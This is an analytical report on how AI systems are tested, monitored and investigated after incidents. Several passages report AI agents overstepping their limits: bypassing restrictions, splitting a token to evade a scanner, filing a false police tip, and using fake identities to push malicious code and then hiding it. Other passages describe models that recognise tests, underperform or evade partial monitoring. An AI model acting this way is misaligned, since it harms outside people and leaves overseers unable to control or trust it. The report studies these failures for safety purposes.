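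The 3/*p* rule can fail even when the agent doesn't recognise every test. Suppose the coding agent would misuse a customer's password in 1 of every 1,000 real sessions, but never does so in the 99% of tests it recognises. It would then misbehave in only 1 of every 100,000 test runs, so the company would need 300,000 trials, instead of 3,000, for a 95% chance of seeing a single failure. If the company ran 3,000 trials and saw no failures, it would conclude that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 1,000, yet the agent would misuse a password about 10,000 times in ten million real sessions.

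Replays reduce this problem for everyday misbehaviour, but much less for the rare and extreme situations that worry people most. Few ChatGPT users have given a model the chance to copy itself to another computer or sabotage a safety experiment, so testers have to invent such situations. Invented situations are easier to recognise as tests. Developers therefore need both kinds of test, but should trust a clean result less when it comes from an invented situation.

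### Harm before release

In January 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. It argued that tests before release suit products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. This disputes an assumption in the argument for a gate so far, that harm begins when the public gets the model.

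METR describes three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Thieves may steal the model and use it without the company's safeguards. Employees may misuse it, and outsiders might not even know that it exists. Or the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its parameters to outside computers. A test just before release comes too late for all three. Theft is especially hard to deal with because the risk lasts as long as the company keeps the model. Withdrawing a product ends its misuse by customers, but thieves can still steal the model's parameters.

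METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but recommends moving some of the effort earlier. Developers would forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, secure the model's parameters, and monitor their own staff and agents. They would also disclose how they make these decisions, since the public bears some of the risk.

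Whether this is the better use of effort depends on the danger. Fraud and bad medical advice do most of their harm through large numbers of users, so a check at release still comes before nearly all of that harm. An AI agent could commit serious sabotage before release, because inside the company it may have access to the code that trains and monitors its successors. Suppose employees use a new agent for 100,000 sessions before release, and each session has a one-in-a-million chance of serious sabotage. The chance of at least one case before release is about 10%. After release, customers would run a hundred times as many sessions every month, but none of them could give the agent the same access.

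Later events have supported METR's view. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during evaluations, one of them involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic also judged that its own use of its models was more likely than outside customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. Anthropic used its most capable model at the time only internally, so a check at public release would not have covered it.

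In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this delay as an experiment and as one of several voluntary steps towards rules he would like to see in law. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, in which case the delays would total 12 weeks.

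How much the wait improves safety depends on what the company does during it. A team that ran 10,000 realistic trials a day would have 140,000 by the end of the 14-day wait, enough to rule out failures more common than about 1 in 47,000 if none occurred. These trials would be a useful check on behaviour that shows up in everyday research, but they would probably miss sabotage that the model attempts once in a million sessions or avoids when it recognises a test. The wait also does not cover other internal work or reduce the risk of theft.

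### Low risk because of limited abilities

Anthropic's August 2026 report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

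The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their work as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change any conclusion during the process. Their agreement is therefore an informed second opinion on Anthropic's argument, which is much weaker evidence than an independent test of its models would be.

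The easiest safety argument to support is often that a model lacks the ability to carry out a harmful plan, which would make it safe whatever its goals. But a model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly and look less capable than it was. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists both hidden abilities and undetected evaluation awareness among the limitations of its assessment. Because models improve, a developer also has to make the argument again for each new one, and the tests may stop being informative. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research can no longer measure further progress, because models score too close to the maximum.

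METR examined that subject in November with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers can check only part of the reasoning, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

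## What monitoring of deployed systems catches, and how fast

Customers of a popular product may run more sessions in a day than its developer could test before release, and may use it for tasks no tester would have thought of. But the failures these customers uncover harm real people, so it matters a great deal how soon the developer notices.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and using what people learn from each to make the next one safer. The company once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it treated early systems with more caution than their apparent power called for and at first withheld the language model GPT-2. It now expects continuous improvement. If that is right, the problems of one system should resemble those of the next,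 and people can deal with them while they are still small.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the release of GPT-2, disputes this history. He says the model did warrant caution at the time, and that the caution was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. In his view, holding a model back for a while can be part of learning from use.

The argument depends on how similar successive models are. OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a failure requires an ability that no released model has, it will not appear early in a mild form in deployed systems.

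OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem that existing evaluations had missed but limited internal use revealed. The model was built to work alone for very long periods, and when a restriction blocked it, it often looked for a way round, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then restored limited access.

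When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated the rest as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low rating partly reflects luck. OpenAI has seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since, but its monitors could have missed some. Because access was limited and internal, the case is better evidence for starting small than for releasing early to the public.

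### Frequent faults appear first

Using a system also reveals which faults matter most to its users. Edward Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, studied design errors that IBM's customers had reported between 1975 and 1980 (dates from Ladkin, 2005, *Taking Software Seriously*). The table groups figures that Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, give for nine major products in Adams's data.

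| How often one user would meet the fault | Share of faults fixed | Share of failures a typical user meets |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,580 to 5,000 years of use | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| Once in 158 to 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| Once in 16 to 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
| Once in 1.6 to 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

Repairing the 1.4% of faults that cause failures most often would prevent more than half of all failures. These faults also tend to show up first, so early repairs prevent the most failures. Littlewood and Strigini use test data from a command and control system to illustrate how quickly the benefit declines. After 40 failures, each followed by a repair, the system's estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. Raising this to 1,054 units took 90 more failures and nearly 12 times as much total running time.

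In the figures from Cobb and Mills, the rarest third of faults cause only 0.8% of the failures a typical user meets. Ladkin nevertheless concludes from Adams that testing can find only the faults behind two thirds of failures, because a third of the reports in Adams concerned faults that would strike less than once in 60,000 months of use, too seldom for testing to find. This confuses the number of faults with the number of failures.

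Some rare faults are not worth repairing, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Suppose each repair has a 1% chance of creating a fault that causes a failure once in five years. The repair then adds an average of 0.002 failures per user per year. Repairing a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years removes only 0.0002, so if all failures were equally bad, the repair would do ten times as much harm as good. Adams concluded that for most defects found after some hundreds of months of use, a typical user should install the fix only after the defect causes them trouble. Retraining an AI model to remove a rare and harmless quirk could do more harm than good for the same reason.

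Rare faults occur much more often in a mass-market product. If each of a million users would encounter a fault once in 5,000 years, it will occur about 200 times a year. The IBM figures also give every failure equal weight. If one of the coding agent's rarest faults wipes a customer's backups, the rarest faults could cause most of the harm even though they cause only 3% of failures.

### From a log entry to a new test

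Suppose the coding agent has grown to ten million uses a day, and in one use in a million it copies a customer's password into a file that other people can read. To find these cases, the company first has to log each request, the files the agent opens, the commands it runs and their results.

One wrong setting can turn off both a filter and the records that would reveal the failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a case of this that lasted eleven months. A company can guard against this by sending a known bad session through its system every day and checking that it raises an alarm.

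Nobody can read ten million sessions a day, so automatic classifiers scan the logs for signs of trouble. Checking each action separately is not enough for an agent that works for hours. OpenAI began to monitor whole sessions after its model, among other things, split a secret access token in two to get it past a scanner.

The company then chooses which sessions people will read. Most will be ones that a classifier flagged, but the company should add a random sample of the others to learn what the classifiers miss. Vadlamani and colleagues warn that automatic filtering adds errors, and that the correct answer about a case may arrive late or never. For example, a reviewer who sees the agent read a password file may have to ask the customer whether the agent had permission.

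If the alarm is real, staff contain the failure, warn affected customers, look for similar sessions and begin a repair. They also turn the failure into a test that later versions must pass. OpenAI says improving a model's results on tests made from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures.

Logs can also improve ordinary testing. Cobb and Mills recommend drawing test cases at random from the way people use a program. Using Adams's data, they calculate that this is 21 times as effective at increasing the average time between failures as trying to cover every path through the code. Their calculation ignores how severe each failure is, so a company that followed the advice strictly would neglect rare but disastrous failures.

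### What each day of delay costs

The harm from a steady failure is roughly

failures per day × (detection lag + repair time) × harm per failure.

The password failure happens ten times a day. Suppose each case costs a customer $10,000 and the repair takes two days. If the company discovers the problem after 3 days, the harm is

10 × (3 + 2) × $10,000 = $500,000.

If it takes 60 days, the harm is

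10 × (60 + 2) × $10,000 = $6,200,000.

Each day costs $100,000, whether staff spend it looking for the failure or repairing it. A switch that let them contain the failure in two hours instead of two days would save about $190,000 in either case. The formula assumes a constant rate, but if attackers share a flaw with one another, failures multiply and each day of delay costs more than the last.

How long it takes to detect a failure depends heavily on false alarms. Suppose reviewers can read 100 sessions a day. One classifier catches half of the password failures but also flags one harmless session in 1,000. A second classifier rechecks the flagged sessions, keeping 80% of the real failures and discarding 99% of the false alarms.

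| Sessions that reviewers choose from | Real failures among them each day | Average wait until a reviewer reads one |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10 in 10,000,000 | 27 years |
| Sessions flagged by the first classifier | 5 in about 10,000 | 20 days |
| Sessions flagged by both classifiers | 4 in about 100 | 6 hours |

The second classifier finds no new cases and misses a fifth of the real ones that reach it, but it saves nearly $2 million by shortening the wait from 20 days to six hours. If the classifiers covered only 10% of sessions, the average wait would rise to two and a half days, and they would miss any failure confined to the other 90%.

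### Published figures on monitoring

Anthropic has released some figures on how it monitors its own use of coding agents. In early 2026, according to the newsletter savvymonk, its automatic monitoring of Claude Code covered at least 10% of prompts for most employees. An AI model checked the agent's edits and commands and flagged about 10,000 of them a week. These monitors missed some internal uses and did not cover customers' use. Anthropic's risk report for that period lists other safeguards, including checks on proposed code changes and ways for outside users to report problems.

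A commentary on the website ai.rud.is (2026) reports that by August, about half the tokens that Anthropic's agents processed passed through a monitor. A second stage removed false alarms and sent about 50 sessions a week to researchers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a further expansion of monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its frontier models. This monitoring is "offline", meaning it examines sessions afterwards, so it can shorten the time it takes to detect a bad action but can't stop the first one.

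The figures of 10,000 and 50 come from different times and count different things, so the share of flagged items that people read is uncertain. It would be one in 200 if both figures described the same system. Neither account gives how many of the 50 sessions turn out to be real problems, or how many real problems the second stage discards. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot estimate the detection lag.

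The monitoring also had known weaknesses. According to ai.rud.is, the August report acknowledged simple ways to disable it. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. In a later review, METR also judged the monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring half of an agent's work will catch at most about half of its misbehavior if it misbehaves at random, and might catch none if the agent can tell which half is monitored.

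OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its whole-session monitor, but it says the first version was deliberately conservative and it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The cost of monitoring is also hard to establish. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. The article suggests that containing such models may now take substantial computing power and slow training. OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks, partly to expand monitoring. For a leading developer, a delay that long could easily cost more than a team of reviewers.

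Some newer monitors examine a model's internal activity, which may reveal things the model leaves out of its written reasoning. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's researchers are making progress in translating this activity into text, and that these tools are becoming the basis of the company's production monitors. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They could still be a useful second check if they catch cases missed by monitors that examine only the model's written output.

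### What the counts leave out

Reports on misuse by customers mostly describe and count cases. OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusers since February 2024. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected an operation against about 30 organisations, then spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. Such reports show that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not what share.

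Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that American crash reports for self-driving cars count incidents without relating them to the distance driven, and that companies differ in how much they learn about their own crashes. A fleet that drives further or keeps better records will report more crashes even if its cars are equally safe. One study of the operator Waymo accounted for distance by relating crashes to 7.14 million miles of driving without a human driver. A fair comparison with human drivers also requires similar roads and conditions.

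An AI company that doubles the share of sessions it monitors may find twice as much misuse even if its customers' behavior hasn't changed. A change in the mix of customers can also mislead it. Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 sessions for teachers and ten times in 100,000 for programmers. If programmers grow from 10% of sessions to 50%, and teachers account for the rest, the overall failure rate rises from 1.9 to 5.5 per 100,000 even though the agent hasn't changed. The company should therefore publish the number of sessions it checked and the failure rate for each kind of use, as well as the number of cases it found.

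### How long drug problems take to appear

Medicine has better records of what testing before release misses. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 new treatments. After approval, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, defined as a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) or a safety announcement by the regulator. For half of the affected treatments, the first event came more than 4.2 years after approval.

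All of these treatments had been through clinical trials. By the 3/*p* rule, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. Of the 123 events in the study, 3 were withdrawals, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were announcements. In most cases, then, the regulator could leave the drug on sale and provide better information. Events were more common among drugs approved close to the regulator's deadline, possibly because decisions were rushed, but the study could not establish the cause.

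An AI company should find many failures far sooner than this. It can search its logs overnight, while a drug regulator often has to wait for doctors to suspect a connection and report it. But logs will not show harm that builds up slowly outside them, such as a user becoming more isolated or programmers losing the skill to check the agent's work. Harms like these may realistically take four years to find. By then the company may have replaced the model several times, and the evidence would be about a product that no longer exists, even if the current one has the same problem.

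### Where monitoring prevents little harm

When the first failure does all the damage, monitoring helps the victims only if it stops the action before the action takes effect. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session while the user examines it, but every false alarm interrupts someone's work, so the company has to accept either more missed cases or more annoyed users. Even a quick response cannot undo the release of information. When OpenAI's model posted a research result publicly against instructions, the company soon closed the post, but other people had already read the idea and later used it. That did little harm, but a quick response could not undo the release of a password or instructions for a weapon either.

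Firms that host an open-weight model can monitor their own customers, but the developer can't make anyone install a fix. Suppose the password failure occurs in an open-weight agent, also used ten million times a day, and half of the remaining use moves to the fixed version every 90 days. The old copies would cause about 1,300 more failures after the fix is ready, compared with about 20 during a two-day repair of a hosted service. This estimate assumes that users want the fix, but an attacker who finds a flaw useful will keep the old version. OpenAI says that developers should consider how malicious people could modify a model, including by further training, before they share its parameters.

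Some customers do not let the developer read their data. A hospital, for example, may forbid the developer to store any records of the agent's sessions. The developer could still run a classifier and keep only the number of alarms, but this would reveal very little about a rare failure. With the first classifier in the table, the count would be about 10,000 a day and would vary by about 100 through chance. That variation would hide the five real cases, even if they doubled to ten. The hospital would need its own reviewers, who would see only the hospital's share of the cases and might wait years for the first one.

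An alarm also prevents little if nobody has the authority to act on it. In the password example, waiting a week for a manager to approve a shutdown adds $700,000 to the harm, however good the classifiers are. OpenAI's monitor lets the user decide whether to resume a paused session. The user can decide quickly and knows the task best, but is also the person who most wants the work finished. For the most serious alarms, the company could require a second person to agree.

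### Starting with a small group

In a staged release, the developer gives the product to a small group and widens access as evidence accumulates. If the company first offers the coding agent to 1% of its customers, who use it 100,000 times a day, the password failure happens about once every ten days. Monitors that catch half of these failures raise the first alarm after an average of two failures, or 20 days. With a full release, two failures would happen in about five hours.

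Releasing to a small group therefore doesn't reduce the number of failures before the first alarm, which averages two in either case. It reduces the failures during delays that don't depend on the number of users, such as the time reviewers take to reach the alarm, managers to make a decision and engineers to repair the fault. If these delays total five days, a full release produces about 50 more failures in that time, while a release to 1% of users produces half a failure on average.

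A short trial with a small group will still miss some rare failures. Two weeks at 1% gives 1.4 million uses, and the password failure has about a 75% chance of occurring at least once. The monitors catch only half of the cases, so they have about a 50% chance of catching at least one. The company can run a longer trial, but the delay costs it sales and keeps a useful product from everyone else.

OpenAI suggests limiting especially risky models to trusted users. These users are unlikely to misuse a model, so monitoring them reveals little about misuse. A random group of customers better predicts how the public will use the model, but it may include an attacker. A company could start with trusted users and move on to a random group after fixing the obvious faults. It can also expand an agent's permissions in stages, letting it read files at first, then edit them, and delete them only if the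 earlier stages have gone well.

Even a developer that plans to publish a model's parameters can first offer the model on its own servers for a few months and watch how people use it. After publishing them, it will learn of most later failures from other people's reports.

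## Incident reports traced back to the stage that could have stopped them

When a system fails, investigators can ask which earlier check would have prevented the harm. If most failures traced back to the same stage, a developer would have a reason to put more effort there. Reviewers tried tracing failures this way for industrial equipment, spacecraft and telecommunications long before anyone tried it for AI, and they disagreed about which stage was weakest.

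### What older reviews blamed

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, studied 34 incidents involving control systems, the electronics and software that run industrial equipment. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats the analysis from the 1995 edition, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the results. HSE blamed 44% of the incidents mainly on inadequate specification, 20% on changes after the equipment entered service, 15% on design and implementation, 15% on operation and maintenance, and 6% on installation and commissioning. On these figures, about three fifths of the failures were present before the equipment started work.

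The 44% figure comes from only 15 of 34 incidents. Even if HSE had picked the incidents at random, the true share could plausibly be from 30% to 60%. HSE also wrote the booklet to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so it had little reason to include incidents that no reasonable check would have caught.

In 1993 Robyn Lutz studied 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all of which could have had significant or catastrophic effects, according to Colyer (2017) in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Testers found them during integration and system testing, so Colyer suggests that the development process could be called effective. The same errors can count against the people who wrote the requirements or in favour of the people who tested the software.

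Blaming the specification can also be unfair, because nobody may have been able to know some of the missing requirements when it was written. Lutz and Mikulski write in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers working on complicated systems such as spacecraft continue to discover requirements during deployment and afterwards.

In *Classification and evaluation of defects in a project retrospective*, Leszak, Perry and Stoll (2002) studied a Lucent Technologies project in which 180 people spent 19 months developing equipment for an optical network. From a random sample of 427 defect reports, they estimated that 71% of defects arose at a later stage, while developers were specifying, designing and coding individual components. Fixing a defect took about 3 days if the team found it during software design or integration, 6 days during system integration and testing,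 and 9 days after delivery. These figures exclude retesting, but they are much closer to the modest increases in the Menzies records than to a hundredfold rise.

The HSE and Lucent findings probably differ in part because they cover different failures. HSE looked at systems that had failed in use, while most of the Lucent defects never reached a customer. Functions that were missing or didn't match the requirements made up 21% of all Lucent defects but 68% of those found after release. Errors in how the program carried out a task made up 34% of all defects but only 14% of those found after release. Similarly, the company that Bloomfield and Guerra studied had its weakest barriers against requirements defects, although a missing function can also come from careless coding.

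The Lucent team also estimated what each remedy would achieve. It linked 66% of the repair effort to problems with reviews and judged that better reviews could influence at most 30% of those defects, saving about 20%. Better testing of individual components could save at most 40% × 35%, or 14%. The team expected better reviews to cost $6,000 to $30,000 and better testing to cost $130,000 to $600,000. These were guesses by people who knew the project, but they are more useful for setting a budget than a count of causes, because they include both the cost and the likely effect of the next measure.

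### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

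OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But none of the tests it ran before deployment measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to release it based on their response.

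That trial partly relied on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it again in a trial. In the model by Littlewood and colleagues, this is like using the same method twice, which is likely to miss the same faults both times.

By Sunday 27 April, three days after the release began, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. The response was quick, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and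 the user trial looks good.

### Three infrastructure bugs at Anthropic

In August 2025 users began to complain that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. According to The Decoder's summary, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system too often selected lower-quality responses.

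Tests of the model before release could not have caught bugs that entered the surrounding infrastructure later. HSE would probably have classed them as changes made after the equipment entered service. A better check would have been to send the same requests through the service before and after each infrastructure change, on every type of hardware, and compare the answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) mentions three hardware platforms, and the answers could have differed on any of them.

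The first bug dates from 5 August, according to snowan's notes, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*. Users noticed the problem well before Anthropic recognised it. Their early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company began to investigate only in late August, when complaints became more frequent and persistent.

According to FAUN.dev, on 2 September Anthropic reversed the setting that corrupted answers, and on 4 September it corrected the routing of requests. The routing fix did not reach all customers on Google's cloud service until 16 September, or all those on Amazon's until 18 September, so some customers may have had the routing bug for 44 days. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its public status site, marked the incident as resolved on 17 September, a day before the fix reached all customers on Amazon's service.

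Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems and, according to InfoQ, is changing its processes to prevent similar ones. The bugs lowered quality without putting anyone in obvious danger, but a wrong setting can also disable a safeguard, as happened with Anthropic's contractor chats.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a police form about a real unsolved murder. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive,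 but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

The mistake arose in the task's design, because the list of forbidden actions did not cover a false witness statement. If the software had let the model read pages but not send anything to them, the list's wording would not have mattered. A method such as STPA might have led the designers to ask when submitting a form could do harm, though that question is much easier to think of in hindsight.

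The notification email went to the police department's spam folder. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until the company found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay unacceptable. They had not passed the tip on for investigation, so no detective spent time on it, but this was due to luck rather than a safeguard in the test.

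Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, some on American government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid its web tool's limits. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact. It notified the agencies involved and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

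### A security test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5.

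In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left instructions online for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used those instructions.

AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable. It had also switched off the developers' safety classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to think it could solve the task only by going outside its limits. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

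The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The project's maintainer had refused the malicious code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents. The obvious earlier check would have been to review the decision about internet access.

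AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It also turned the incident into a test for other models, described in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). AI models simulated the whole exercise, so nothing could reach a real person. GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had again switched off the classifiers, so the result reflects the model's tendencies rather than how often the released product would attack.

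### Comparing the four cases

| | GPT-4o update | Claude infrastructure bugs | False police tip | UK AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the problem entered | Training rewards | Infrastructure that runs the models | Design of the task | Decision to allow internet access, and task errors |
| Earlier check that could have caught it | A sycophancy test, or acting on testers' doubts | Comparing answers after each infrastructure change | Reviewing which actions the software allowed | Reviewing internet access for more capable models |
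| What caught it | Early use and feedback | User complaints | Anthropic's test logs | General security monitoring |
| Detection lag | About 3 days | About 3 weeks | 72 days | Up to 3 days |
| Repair | New system prompt, then the earlier version | Reversed changes and corrected routing | None for the tip itself; Anthropic notified the agencies | Stopped the runs and isolated the machines |
| Lasting change | Behaviour can block a release | Revised internal processes | No live internet until monitoring is reliable | Tighter network controls and live monitoring |

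The cases give only limited support to the idea that organisations ignore warnings. Only OpenAI clearly overruled a specific doubt about the system it was about to release. Anthropic received early complaints about Claude's quality, but they were hard to tell from ordinary grumbling. AISI had an outdated judgement about risk, and the accounts of the police tip mention no warning. In another case, CyberScoop reports that OpenAI found the behaviour behind its agents' intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI could have acted then, but only if someone could have recognised where the behaviour might lead.

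In the two cases involving real websites and people, the organisations responded by restricting internet access, which is a design change. In its September assessment, Anthropic likewise says it believes that isolating the test environments would have prevented the four break-ins. Testers had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner.

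Cutting off the internet is a good fix for a test, but many products need the connection. The coding agent, for example, may have to download software or read a public bug report. For these products, the developer also has to improve the model's behaviour or block particular actions while the model is running. Anthropic has built a classifier for its tests that blocks a model's attempts to escape the test environment or use the internet in unexpected ways, and alerts a person.

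Monitoring after the event was less reliable. Anthropic ran a newer monitor of written reasoning on the records of the three break-ins it had studied most closely. The monitor missed the one by Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of reasoning in simulated versions of the AISI test. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers saw similar results in models from other companies, so better network controls address only part of the problem.

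Newer models behaved better in later tests, but the reason is uncertain. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

Two of the four cases occurred wholly or partly in evaluations, as did all four of Anthropic's break-ins. UK AISI also points to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI and Meta. The risk is probably greatest when testers give a capable model a hacking task, remove its safeguards and leave it connected to the internet.

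The rate depends heavily on the test. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. In its first search of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude might have had internet access, Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic was looking for break-ins, while AISI also counted lesser actions, but the gap is still far too wide for either figure to serve as a general rate.

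### Hindsight and changing explanations

The GPT-4o testers' doubts look decisive now because the update went wrong. Suppose a company prepares 100 updates, five of them harmful, and testers feel uneasy about four of the harmful ones and 19 of the others. Only 4 of their 23 warnings, or 17%, are correct. Someone investigating one of those four harmful updates sees the correct warning but not the 19 false alarms.

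Holding back every update that worries a tester would then delay 19 harmless ones to stop four harmful ones. That could still be worthwhile if a delay lasts a few days and a harmful update reaches hundreds of millions of people. But justifying it requires weighing the effects of all the delays, most of which are missing from an account of one failure.

Investigators can also disagree about causes, as analysts at Lucent often did about the same defect. They could name several causes for each defect, and they cited inadequate reviews for 48% of defects, time pressure for 40% and individual mistakes for about 33%. These add up to 121%, so fixing one cause might prevent some of the same defects as fixing another. The AISI case has the same difficulty, because the institute's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

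An organisation may change its explanation within weeks. In July, Anthropic described three of its break-ins as closer to operational failures, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September, the company had rerun the model with altered evidence, examined its internal activity, and concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence with bias and acted recklessly. The first explanation was a reason to spend more on secure test environments, and the second was a reason to spend more on training as well. Anthropic then searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

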